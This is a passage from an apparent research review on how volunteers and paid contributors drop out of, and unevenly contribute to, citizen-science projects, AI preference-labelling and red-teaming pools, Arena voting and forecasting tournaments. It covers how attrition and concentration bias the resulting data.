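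*Never Too Old, Cold or Dry to Watch the Sky* applies this method to CoCoRaHS and finds that volunteers' age at sign-up predicts how long they stay. The median 19- or 20-year-old left after 13 days, and the median 69- or 70-year-old after just over three years. When the researchers allowed for other factors, such as the local climate, a volunteer about ten years older than another was about 13% less likely to leave at any given time. Men stayed for a median of 444 days and women for 207. Early activity predicted retention better than age did. People who reported every day in their first month stayed for a median of 5.4 years.

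These figures depend on when volunteers are counted as having joined and left. Time is measured from sign-up, and the 28% of people who never reported anything are counted as having left on the first day. Others are counted as having left after a year without reporting anything, although about 8% of those counted as having left later came back. Only about 30% of volunteers gave their age. The rest stayed longer, with a median of 405 days compared with 253. The researchers suspect that older people were less willing to give their age, in which case the volunteers are even older on average than the recorded ages indicate.

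Selective attrition on this scale could easily change an average opinion, but it has little effect on a rainfall reading, because the water level in the gauge doesn't depend on who reads it. Attrition can still leave gaps in the map, since a place whose only volunteer quits no longer has a reading.

Most logs contain less detail about who stays. Strasser and colleagues used first names in usernames to estimate that men made up about 92% of SETI@home's volunteers, 68% of Galaxy Zoo's, 56% of iNaturalist's and 51% of eBird's. In a sample of profiles from six computing projects, over 60% of people who mentioned an occupation worked in science or IT, and another 20% had studied one of those fields.

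The gender figures cover everyone who signed up, so they can't show whether men stay longer than women. The occupation figures come from BOINC user profiles, which only 2% of users had filled in. About a third of the sampled profiles mentioned a profession, and people who write profiles tend to be more committed than other users. If scientists and programmers are also more likely to name their jobs, their true share is lower than reported.

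### A few people do most of the work

Strasser and colleagues found Gini coefficients ranging from 0.76 for iNaturalist to 0.84 for Galaxy Zoo, with SETI@home in between. On Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort galaxies by shape, the busiest 10% supplied 79% of the classifications over 30 days in November 2019. The busiest 10% supplied 71% of the computing on SETI@home and 69% of the observations on iNaturalist. The least active half supplied 2% to 6% of the work on each project.

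Similar coefficients can have different causes. One SETI@home volunteer could do a hundred times as much work as another by owning more powerful computers, without spending more time on the project. The project's leader boards prompted some volunteers to buy computers for this purpose. Galaxy Zoo volunteers, by contrast, have to give their attention to every classification.

*Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (Sauermann and Franzoni, 2015) followed seven data-analysis projects that began on Zooniverse in 2010, each for its first 180 days. The projects attracted 100,386 users, and the busiest 10% supplied between 71% and 88% of the classifications, depending on the project. The paper traced much of this concentration to whether users came back. On average, 73% of users took part on only one day, and together they supplied 15% of the classifications. The average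 person who returned therefore did about 15 times as much as the average person who didn't. Even among the 4% of users with at least seven active days, visits became less frequent, with the average gap growing from 5.2 days after the first visit to 8.3 days after the sixth.

Total activity in these projects also tended to decline after launch, with bursts when an organiser wrote to volunteers or the press covered a project. One burst coincided with an article in *Time* about Planet Hunters, a project that looks for planets around other stars. A publicity campaign can hide attrition in the monthly totals, because newcomers replace people who have stopped. Sauermann and Franzoni checked whether people who joined a project early were more likely to return than those who joined late, and found that this varied by project.

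In *The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation*, Allf and Larson (2025) found that drop-off was also high among volunteers recruited through their employer. They studied a large US company that offered its employees a choice of citizen-science projects as part of a volunteering programme. Over nearly three years, 13,425 employees gave 31,143 hours. The median volunteer gave one hour, and 62% took part in a single project on a single day. Only 6% gave more than five hours, and the busiest fifth gave 64% of the hours.

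Allf and Larson linked background to hours worked for a few hundred employees who answered a survey. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that Black volunteers gave 25% fewer hours than White volunteers, and that each additional year of age was associated with about 1% more time. The age difference is in the same direction as in CoCoRaHS but much smaller. An employer could therefore recruit a varied group of volunteers and still get a disproportionate share of the hours from some demographic groups.

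Counting people is harder when a project lets them work without an account. BashTheBug, another Zooniverse project, asks volunteers to judge from photographs which concentration of an antibiotic stops tuberculosis bacteria growing. Fowler, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers reproducibly and accurately measure the minimum inhibitory concentrations*, report 778,202 classifications by 9,372 volunteers. Of the volunteers, 1,115 classified a single image, and almost half classified ten or fewer. Based on the published counts, that half supplied at most about 4% of the classifications. The ten most active volunteers supplied about 13%.

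The figure of 9,372 is too high, because the site counted anyone without an account as a new user each session. In the first 100 days, only 3,733 of the 6,237 apparent users had registered. So some of the people who seem to have looked at a few images and left were regular visitors who never logged in. This makes attrition look worse than it was and probably raises the Gini coefficient, which Fowler and colleagues put at 0.85.

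In a survey of 63 Zooniverse projects, Gini coefficients for how unevenly volunteers contributed ranged from 0.54 to 0.94. The most unequal project was Supernova Hunters, which releases a small batch of new telescope images every week. Volunteers return weekly for the chance to be the first to spot an exploding star, and a small group classifies most of the batch before others arrive. Visitors to its classification page were mostly men, and people over 65 were the largest age group. The weekly schedule keeps people coming back but may exclude those who aren't free at the right time, so improving retention can conflict with making the pool more representative.

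### Why volunteer computing can tolerate turnover

BOINC has to produce correct results from computers that its users don't control. A computer may overheat or run faulty software, and its owner may fake results to climb a leader board. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes the usual safeguard, in which the project's server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if both return matching ones. If the results don't match, the server sends a third copy, and continues until enough results agree or it reaches a set limit.

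Two results can count as matching without being identical, because processors round numbers slightly differently. SETI@home accepted two reports of a signal if their frequencies differed by no more than 0.1 hertz and their other measurements were close enough. In some simulations, small rounding differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these simulations, BOINC can send every copy of a job to the same type of computer.

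With a deadline, a project's server can send a job to someone else if a volunteer leaves before finishing it. *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) describes a project that typically gives volunteers two weeks to return a result. The project required three matching results in its first year and two after that, from computers belonging to different people. Some jobs on other projects run for weeks or months, so BOINC also lets a computer upload partial results along the way, which may still be scientifically useful if the volunteer then quits.

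Running every job twice cuts a project's capacity by at least half, but BOINC can recover most of the loss. The server counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed the check. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server checks only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count rises. A veteran's computer then produces nearly one verified result per job, about twice as many as a newcomer's. Replacing a veteran with a newcomer who owns the same model of computer therefore reduces output for a while.

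Turnover in volunteer computing can slow the work, but it doesn't change the results. Suppose that 1,000 identical computers each run ten jobs a day and that the project runs every job twice. It gets 5,000 verified results a day. If the owners of 700 computers leave, it gets 1,500, and the backlog takes more than three times as long to clear. The remaining computers still produce the same results that the missing ones would have, because the results depend on the data and the program, not on who owns the machine.

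People's judgments aren't interchangeable in this way. The earlier pool of 1,000 was evenly split on whether a chatbot should comply with borderline requests, but after drop-off, 85% of the labels favoured complying. Suppose the organiser now copies BOINC's rule by drawing two labels at random for each request, and a third if they conflict. The first two labels would both favour complying for 72% of requests, and tie-breaking labels would raise the share of verdicts for complying to 94%. With labels from all the original sign-ups, that share would have been half. The rule makes the verdicts look more consistent while moving them further from what the sign-ups thought.

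The rule works for computers because a mismatch means at least one result is wrong, but when two people disagree about a borderline request, they may both be reporting their views accurately.

BashTheBug falls between the two cases, because its volunteers use their judgment but the question has a correct answer. Fowler and colleagues found that the median or most common answer from 11 to 17 volunteers was accurate enough, although the volunteers needed no training in microbiology. A different set of volunteers would probably have produced much the same measurements. However, the researchers checked accuracy on the roughly half of images for which a laboratory scientist and a computer program had given the same answer, and they acknowledge that these may have been easier to read.

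Labelling projects that check for agreement share one of BOINC's weaknesses. When nearly all jobs have the same answer, a cheat can return that answer every time and usually pass the check. If 95% of a set of chatbot replies are harmless, an annotator who marks them all as harmless without reading them will nearly always agree with a careful colleague. Anderson's remedy for BOINC is to make the program also report numbers that depend on the intermediate steps of the calculation. The organiser of a labelling project could ask for a short reason with each label, but a reason is much harder to check than a number.

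### Do heavy contributors judge better?

Concentration can help on factual tasks if the busiest people are also the most accurate, but Sauermann and Franzoni could measure only their speed. In six of the seven projects, the busiest 10% were faster than the rest, taking on average 14% less time per classification. They typically weren't faster on their first day but became faster over later visits. This suggests learning, but people can also speed up by taking less care, so their judgments may not have improved.

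The CoCoRaHS researchers looked at the quality of reports in each volunteer's first year. People who were more active in their first month left fewer gaps in their records, and slightly fewer of their reports were later edited. However, they were a little less likely to enter a reading on the day they took it. Edits are an ambiguous measure of quality, because a careful volunteer may correct a mistake that a careless one never notices.

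A better way to measure skill is to mix in tasks with known answers. Space Warps, a Zooniverse project, asked volunteers to find gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The organisers added simulated lenses to some images and included others that they knew contained none. They used the answers to estimate how often each volunteer spotted a lens and how often they raised a false alarm, then weighted the volunteer's other classifications accordingly. This separates skill from effort, so a skilled volunteer who left after 20 images still has some influence, while someone who guesses at thousands has almost none. The organisers would still have to distinguish improvement through practice from the early exit of weak volunteers, who may leave sooner if the site tells them when they have missed a lens.

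Galaxy Zoo had no answer key for most of its images, so its organisers measured how often each volunteer agreed with the others and gave less weight to those who rarely did. This weighting is a reasonable way to limit the influence of vandals and random clicking, and astronomers can check the results against professional classifications. In the chatbot example, the same weighting would further reduce the influence of the cautious people who stayed.

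### Uneven recording of wildlife

Volunteers on Zooniverse classify the images the site shows them, but iNaturalist and eBird users choose where to go and what to report. On those two platforms, drop-off and the concentration of work among a few volunteers therefore affect which places and species appear in the data, as well as who describes them. Just over half of iNaturalist's participants are in the United States and another fifth are in Europe. A tenth of the active observers supply 69% of the observations, so the geographic spread of iNaturalist records partly reflects where those observers live and travel.

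This unevenness can bias models trained on the records. Suppose that a bird is equally common in two regions and that each observer reports it ten times a year. With 90 observers in one region and ten in the other, a year's data will contain 900 records from the first and 100 from the second. A model that treats the number of records as a measure of abundance will estimate that the bird is nine times as common in the first region. If half of the observers in the second region then quit, its records will fall to 50 a year and the model's estimate of the population there will halve, even if the number of birds has not changed.

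Researchers can correct both errors if they know how much time people spent looking. In this example, the number of reports per observer is the same everywhere and doesn't change when people leave. eBird asks observers how long they watched, how far they travelled and whether they listed every species they identified. A complete list also shows which species the observer didn't find. Without one, the observer may have seen a missing species but not reported it. These corrections can't supply data from places that nobody visits.

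Species-recognition models have a related problem. iNaturalist trains its model on photographs that observers upload. Suppose two beetle species look alike and are equally common, but one lives near cities and has 900 photographs in the training data while the other has 100. Given a photograph that could show either, a model that has learned these proportions will favour the city beetle by nine to one. If users accept its suggestions without checking, some photographs of the rural beetle will enter the training data under the wrong name.

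Strasser and colleagues argue that projects should monitor who takes part now that volunteers' data help to train AI. The same concern applies to other pools in which contributors choose their own material. For example, when a group of users leaves Chatbot Arena, the ranking loses their prompts as well as their votes.

### What the logs leave out

A log records that someone stopped but not why, and some people who stop have moved to another project. Strasser and colleagues found that 36% of SETI@home's once-active participants joined another BOINC project. Over 66% of the participants in Milkyway@home, also a BOINC project, had come from other BOINC projects, mostly SETI@home. SETI@home's own log would show these people as lost, although they were still volunteering for science. Annotators may likewise move between labelling companies, and a company with only its own records can't tell whether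 someone has moved to a competitor or given up the work.

Researchers can survey volunteers about why they stay or leave, but those who answer tend to be more persistent. Allf and Larson could check this against a log of the whole programme. Among survey respondents who took part in a project, 53% did so only once, compared with 62% of all volunteers, and 38% tried more than one project, compared with 27%.

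Logs can also show whether people who left judged differently from those who stayed, provided that they record each person's answers as well as the dates. For example, 1,115 BashTheBug volunteers classified only one image. Researchers could compare their judgments with the first judgments that long-term volunteers made on the same images. Using only first judgments would exclude the effects of practice, and a difference would be direct evidence of selective attrition. The comparison still wouldn't cover people who leave before doing anything, such as the 28% of CoCoRaHS volunteers who never sent in a report.

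## Participation records from feedback labelling and red-teaming

Participation records for the pools of people who train and test AI systems are much less detailed than those for volunteer science projects. Most accounts give the number of contributors and some idea of how unevenly they worked, but few include the dates needed to show how long each person stayed. The most detailed accounts date from 2022 to 2024, so they are better evidence of how people in such pools behave than of how AI companies run the pools now.

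### Paid teams

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues describe a four-part screening process. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs by quality, and the researchers checked how often the answers to both tasks matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive requests, which the researchers graded, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6 out of 7, but made the final choice subjectively.

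Half of this process selected people for agreeing with OpenAI's researchers, which can narrow the range of opinion before anyone leaves. The contractors it selected did not agree with one another unusually often. They agreed on 73% of comparisons, compared with 77% for a separate group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without a screening test. The two groups may have compared different outputs, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of screening.

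To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers to rank for each. If the contractors shared the work equally, each ranked the answers to about 830 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed roughly a quarter of the choices between two answers. With only one label per comparison, there is no way to tell which ones. If one contractor replaced another, the labels could change without any visible disagreement in the data.

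Most of the reward model's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. This second pool had its own bias because the company had started its waiting list with its own employees. OpenAI used at most about 200 prompts from each customer, which stopped heavy users from dominating. Ouyang and colleagues mention no similar limit for the contractors and don't report how many labels each supplied.

Nineteen contractors, about half of the team, answered an anonymous demographic survey. About three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points.

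Anthropic recruited more openly and did most of its selection afterwards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to chat with its models and choose the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 of them supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers then read these workers' conversations, listed those whose writing was sophisticated and varied as "select" workers, and kept working with them throughout the project. They also hired people through Upwork, but found that Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster.

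Because the researchers read the work of prolific people first, a thoughtful worker who left after three conversations had little chance of joining the list. The researchers also assumed that people who wrote well would judge well, and didn't select workers for agreement with their own choices. When they checked later, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random clicking. Careless work could explain the low agreement, but so could a real difference in what the two groups found helpful or harmful.

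The dataset contained about 162,000 comparisons. If the 20 busiest people supplied 80% of them throughout, they averaged about 6,500 each. The researchers warn that the pool changed during the project and that its quality probably improved. In one experiment, they retrained the assistant about once a week on fresh comparisons, and some of its improvement may have come from better workers instead of the weekly retraining.

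Small teams are also vulnerable when people leave. For *The Uli Dataset* (2023), 19 experts signed on to label social-media posts for gender-based abuse, seven in English and six each in Hindi and Tamil. The organisers paid them per post and let them stop at any time. The target was 8,000 posts in each language, with a fifth labelled by three people and the rest by one, for a total of 11,200 labels per language. In a team of six, each annotator would have to label about 1,870 posts, and if one left, the other five would have to label 2,240 each. The organisers expected some people to drop out and assigned some posts to more than three annotators, but the finished dataset still fell short of its target.

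### Volunteer projects

OpenAssistant attracted over 13,500 volunteers, who completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each. Kilcher and colleagues chart the distribution but don't give the share of contributions that came from "power users". They also suspect that some people used automated tools to enter data. If so, the task counts for the most productive accounts may overstate how much human judgment they contributed.

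Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the project used a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the full dataset, 52,159 (78%) consist of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery. For most purposes, Kilcher and colleagues recommend training on the 10,968 completed conversations. A volunteer who wrote two prompts and left is therefore counted among the 13,500 volunteers but probably had no effect on a model trained this way.

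Publicity also influenced who joined. English dominates the data because the project grew out of an English-speaking programming community, and so does Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project. Retaining every volunteer would not have corrected this imbalance.

Kilcher and colleagues report that the annotators were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. They surveyed contributors through the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and received 270 responses, equal to 2% of the volunteers. They note that the survey favoured people who used Discord and were active at the time. The results may describe the people who did most of the work better than they describe everyone who joined.

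Aya's demographic figures, by contrast, cover registered users, whether or not they went on to contribute, because the sign-up form asked for age and gender. Among those who answered, about 68% were men, 28.5% were women, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. These figures don't show whether the women stayed as long as the men, but the project could find out, since it also recorded what each user did.

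Aya's volunteers typically contributed for one short period. Singh and colleagues report averages of 1.3 sessions and five active days, so a session must often have covered several days. The project set no quota. The login page at first accepted only Discord accounts, which may have kept some people from ever starting. The organisers added Google accounts after learning that Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries.

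A handful of departures could keep a language with few speakers in the pool out of the dataset. Aya's users registered for 134 languages and dialects, but the project released data only for the 65 languages with at least 50 contributions. The median language had 15 annotators. English had 130, of whom 95 spoke it as a second language. Malagasy had the most examples (14,597) and one of the most even distributions of work, while Kurdish had 79 examples. Europe accounted for 42 of the 101 languages the organisers first prioritised but less than 14% of the contributions. Asia supplied 59% and Africa 27%.

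Early guidance may help more people start contributing after they sign up. OSDG, a project whose volunteers match texts to the United Nations' development goals, gave newcomers a compulsory ten-text exercise, weekly webinars and a live chat. *OSDG 2.0* (2022) reports that about 72% of registered participants had reviewed at least one text. The comparable figures are at most 54% for Aya and 22% for Foldit. However, the 72% may include people who labelled only the exercise texts, and the project didn't compare participation with and without the guidance.

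The 2025 Icelandic dataset shows most clearly how drop-off can affect one question more than another. Its designers recruited 170 annotators, mostly through Facebook groups, and offered a prize to one chosen at random instead of paying everyone. The group was almost evenly split between men and women, the average age was 38, and 65% had a university degree. The median was 27.5 labels per annotator, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the total.

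The designers had selected 1,200 comments for each of 25 tasks. The table shows how far the annotators got with five of them.

| Task | Comments with at least one label | Comments with two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sentiment | 1,099 | 837 |
| Toxicity | 981 | 585 |
| Hate speech | 877 | 429 |
| Sadness | 381 | 49 |
| Contempt | 342 | 37 |

Only 37 of the 1,200 comments have a second label for contempt, so nearly every comment labelled for contempt was judged by just one person. *Hotter and Colder* offers two explanations for the imbalance between tasks. People may have tired before reaching the later tasks, and the recruitment advertisements stressed the fight against hate speech and toxic behaviour, which probably drew people to those tasks. The designers suggest showing each person the tasks in random order. This would spread the losses across tasks, though people who joined to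 fight hate speech might still skip the others.

A minimum workload can also make contributions more even. *Wikibench* (2024), a study in which Wikipedia editors labelled edits to help evaluate AI tools, asked participants for ten labels a day for up to five days. Every participant supplied more than 50 labels, half supplied more than 150, and nobody strongly dominated. But they had agreed to this workload in advance, so people with less time may not have joined.

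### Research panels

PRISM was a research project in which people talked to 21 language models and scored the answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They matched the UK and US samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set up 33 national studies with quotas so that countries with many active Prolific workers would not fill all the places. The participants came from 75 countries of birth but were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

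Kirk and colleagues first surveyed everyone about their background and what they wanted from AI, then asked each person for six conversations. At that rate, 1,500 people would have produced 9,000 conversations, but the dataset contains 8,011, or 11% fewer. That total is equivalent to about 1,335 people holding six each, though some people held fewer and others held more. Because everyone was asked for the same small number, a group of enthusiasts could not supply most of the data, as one did at Anthropic.

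The instructions required at least two turns per conversation and encouraged participants to vary the length up to ten, but many stopped soon after the second. Longer conversations therefore come from a smaller and perhaps more interested group.

PRISM surveyed people's views before they talked to the models, which is its most useful feature for studying attrition. An identifier links each score to the survey, so researchers can compare the stated preferences of people who went on to talk to the models with those of people who stopped after the survey. They can also select different groups from the panel and see which models each group prefers, as Kirk and colleagues did.

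A panel can lose many more people before the conversation begins. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment, also on Prolific, in which people spoke aloud with an AI. Of the 1,082 people who accepted the task, 192 never opened the survey, 870 passed the first attention check, and 616 remained in the final analysis. The study therefore lost 43% of those who accepted and 29% of those who passed the check. Of the 254 people lost after the check, 107 never opened the conversation page and another 92 opened it but held no conversation, so 78% of these losses came before the person had said anything to the AI. The need to speak aloud may have put people off or caused technical trouble, so a typed task could lose fewer.

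The researchers found no statistically significant difference in attrition between the experimental groups, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.064). Similar attrition helps protect the comparison between groups, but it doesn't show that the people who left would have judged the AI the same way as those who stayed, which is what matters when an organiser trains a model on a panel's average opinion.

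The pools behind recent preference datasets range in size from 3,603 paid annotators in the 2025 panel to 46 expert graders in the 2026 study of rubrics, who wrote about 20 reviews each. A pool of 46 can lose much of its knowledge of a subject when one specialist leaves.

### People nobody recruited

AI companies also collect judgments from ordinary users of their products. In 2023, ChatGPT users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer and add a comment. If they asked for a second answer, they could also say whether it was better than the first. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) note in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used feedback on untrue answers, along with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts.

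Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, 63% had rated a second answer and 29% had written a comment. These rates don't apply to ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts and asked Prolific respondents in advance whether they had given feedback. They say that the number of users who give feedback is not freely available, so the true share could be very small.

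The survey suggests which users leave the most feedback. Over three-quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men and 21% worked or had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment, though both associations were weak. About half of those who clicked thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. A daily user who gives feedback half the time would supply over 180 ratings a year, compared with 12 from a monthly user who always gives it.

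About a third of the respondents who had not used any of the feedback features didn't know the features existed. People who tried ChatGPT, disliked it and stopped using it can't rate later answers, so the feedback increasingly comes from people who liked it enough to keep using it.

Voting on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is also optional. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the votes reflect both who uses the site and who chooses to vote. The site gives visitors a reason to vote by revealing the names of the two models only afterward. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had attracted millions of participants and over three million votes by April 2025. If "millions" means at least two million, participants cast an average of no more than about 1.5 votes each. Since some people vote many times, a large share must have voted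 once or not at all.

By contrast, *3D Arena* reports that users of the site for computer-generated 3D objects cast a median of eight votes and a mean of 15.2. The two sites may count users differently, so the difference in averages doesn't show that these users are ten times as committed. An average over everyone who took part would be lower than an average over voters alone, because it would include people who read two answers and left without voting.

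Arena has published a log of about 1.8 million comparisons from April 2023 to August 2024. It gives each voter an identifier based on their network address, which makes it possible to follow some voters over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found 24,508 identifiers that had voted on unchanged models over at least a month. That would be only 27% of the 90,000 users the site had by January 2024, and the share was probably lower by August, because the number of votes had grown more than sevenfold. Identifiers don't correspond exactly to people, since someone who votes from home and then from work is counted twice, and colleagues who share an office network may be counted as one voter.

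The study tested whether people were becoming harder to please, using votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same. For any given pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Within the same voter, the rise was 1.9 points a month. Newcomers' chance of rejecting both answers in their first recorded vote also rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. The pool would therefore have become harsher even if nobody had left, and replacing the people who left did not restore the old standard. Voters' choices of which model was better were much steadier.

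This drift could mislead anyone who compares people who left early with people who stayed. Suppose those who left voted in January and those who stayed voted in July. At 1.7 points a month, the stayers would reject both answers about 10 points more often, even if the two groups had the same standards at any given time. A fair comparison has to use votes cast in the same month and on the same models.

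### Red-teaming

In their 2022 exercise, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, who made 38,961 attacks. If about 50 people made 80% of the attacks, they averaged over 600 each, while the remaining 270 or so averaged fewer than 30.

Only 115 of the participants, or 35%, answered a survey on their background. About 82% of respondents were white, none was under 25, and roughly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link it to the attacks or use it to tell whether the 50 most active participants resembled the rest.

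The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so workers could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused one template with small changes, which let them submit many attempts without thinking much about whether each was useful. The number of attacks can therefore keep growing while the variety of faults found hardly changes.

Even conscientious red-teamers tend to keep looking for the kinds of fault they already know. Suppose that a model has 100 kinds of fault and that each person knows how to look for five of them, chosen at random. With 1,000 attempts in total, ten people making 100 attempts each would look for about 40 kinds between them, while fifty people making 20 each would look for about 92. If the faults are easy to expose, the larger group would find more than twice as many kinds.

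The larger group's advantage shrinks when faults are hard to expose. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, both groups find about nine kinds of fault, because the group of fifty looks for more kinds but makes fewer attempts at each. The group of ten would do clearly better only if its members improved with practice or started with better knowledge than the fifty. An organiser who loses most red-teamers after a few sessions should therefore worry most about losing variety, unless the remaining few are improving quickly.

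Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each person was and found large differences. They then repeated their main analysis, which compared how well different models resisted attack, while controlling for how prolific and skilled each person was, and the results did not change significantly. This supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't show that the red-teaming found the full range of faults, since all the models could have weaknesses that none of the 50 busiest people thought to look for.

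Reviewers sorted a random sample of 1,000 attacks into 20 topics. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common, and self-harm and terrorism were among the less common. The models may still be unsafe on topics that drew few attacks. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement with the original attackers and one another was 0.32, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The number of faults found therefore depends on who judges the attacks as well as who makes them.

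Organisers can also measure participation in hours, which are harder to inflate through repetition than the number of attempts. *STAR* (2024) reports 1,614 hours of red-teaming and 1,622 hours of annotation, all by people living in the US. Its participants were more varied than the 2022 survey respondents, with 55% white and 24% Black. Annotation took about as many hours as red-teaming, so losing annotators could delay such a project as much as losing red-teamers.

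Public events also draw people into red-teaming. At DEF CON 31, a hacker conference in 2023, visitors tested eight models from leading AI companies. The 2025 contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran set everyone the same 11 challenges. Fixed challenges prevent a few people from filling the results with one kind of attack, since nobody gains by solving the same challenge twice. However, the organisers' choice of challenges limits which kinds of fault the contest can reveal, because participants have little reason to look for others.

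### Which stages the pools report

The table brings together the counts for the main pools, with a dash where there is no figure.

| Pool | Signed up or applied | Contributed | How long people stayed | How evenly they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | – | about 40 hired | – | – |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | – | – | – | about 80% from roughly 20 people |
| Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming | – | 324 | – | about 80% from about 50 people |
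| OpenAssistant | – | over 13,500 | – | chart only |
| Aya | 2,997 | at most about 1,600 in the dataset | five active days on average | five or fewer people did everything in 12 languages |
| PRISM | 1,500 completed the survey | 8,011 conversations | one task of about 70 minutes | six conversations requested from each person |
| Icelandic comments | – | 170 | – | less active half supplied at most 12% |
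| ChatGPT feedback buttons | – | – | – | – |
| Arena | millions of participants | – | 24,508 identifiers active over at least a month | – |
| 2025 red-teaming contest | 504 | 217 solved a challenge | ten-day event | median of 10 challenges out of 11 |

Only Aya, PRISM and the 2025 contest have an entry in every column. PRISM's single task and the ten-day contest were too short to show how long people keep contributing. Aya's count of contributors is an estimate from the published averages. Records for the commercial pools are the least complete. OpenAI reported how many contractors it hired for InstructGPT, but not how many it turned away, how many left before the end or how the work was divided. For ChatGPT's feedback buttons, the public doesn't know how many people click them or how those people differ from other users.

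Labelling companies must keep records of each person's work to pay them, and presumably know who passed their tests, when each person last worked and whether the company dismissed them. They could publish useful totals without identifying anyone. For each month's recruits, a company could report how many applied, qualified, completed a first task and were still working three months later, along with the share of labels that came from the busiest 10%. It could also give every newcomer the same few items and report how the answers of people who soon left compared with those of people who stayed.

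## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels followed over time

Organisers of forecasting tournaments already keep most of the records that labelling companies could publish. They follow the same people for months, date every judgment and eventually learn from events which forecasts were right. They can therefore compare the accuracy of people who stay and people who leave, which is rarely possible in other pools. The results apply best to tasks with a correct answer, and less well to judgments that no later event will settle, such as whether a chatbot should have declined a borderline request.

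The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for any other. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so and 0.50 by exaggerating to 90%.

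A tournament's scores also depend on how it treats absence. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) averaged each person's score over all the days a question was open. A forecast counted until the person changed it, and the researchers filled in the median score for the days before someone's first forecast. This method is lenient toward people who start late but penalizes those who leave. Suppose that in January two people give a 60% chance to an event that is almost certain by March and does happen. One returns and raises the forecast to 95%, which lowers their daily score from 0.32 to 0.005 (lower is better). The other has quit and keeps scoring 0.32 until the question closes. A poor ranking may therefore reflect absence more than bad judgment.

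### Selection before the count began

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began sponsoring in 2011. The teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two seasons, which covered 199 questions.

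The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Entrants needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who met the requirements, 83% were men and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. Attrition was 7% in Year 1, which began with 2,246 participants, and 3% in Year 2, which began with 1,648.

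These are very low rates for a task that lasts most of a year, but many of the people likely to quit had probably left before anyone counted them. Two hours of tests would put off most people with only a passing interest. Mellers and colleagues don't say how many people began the tests. If 5,000 had begun them, attrition from that point to the end of Year 1 would have been 58%.

The two rates also seem to leave out people who finished one season and skipped the next. Returning participants made up 86% of the Year 2 group, or about 1,417 people. Even if all of them had started in Year 1, about 37% of the original 2,246 had gone by the start of the second season. Mellers and colleagues suggest that attrition was so low in Year 2 because most participants already knew the task. Those participants had also shown they were willing to come back.

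The project paid everyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season, regardless of accuracy. It paid $150 for the first season and $250 for the second, plus $100 for people who came back. The money may have kept some people going until they reached the minimum, but it doesn't explain why the average participant answered 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second.

### Separating training and teamwork from selection

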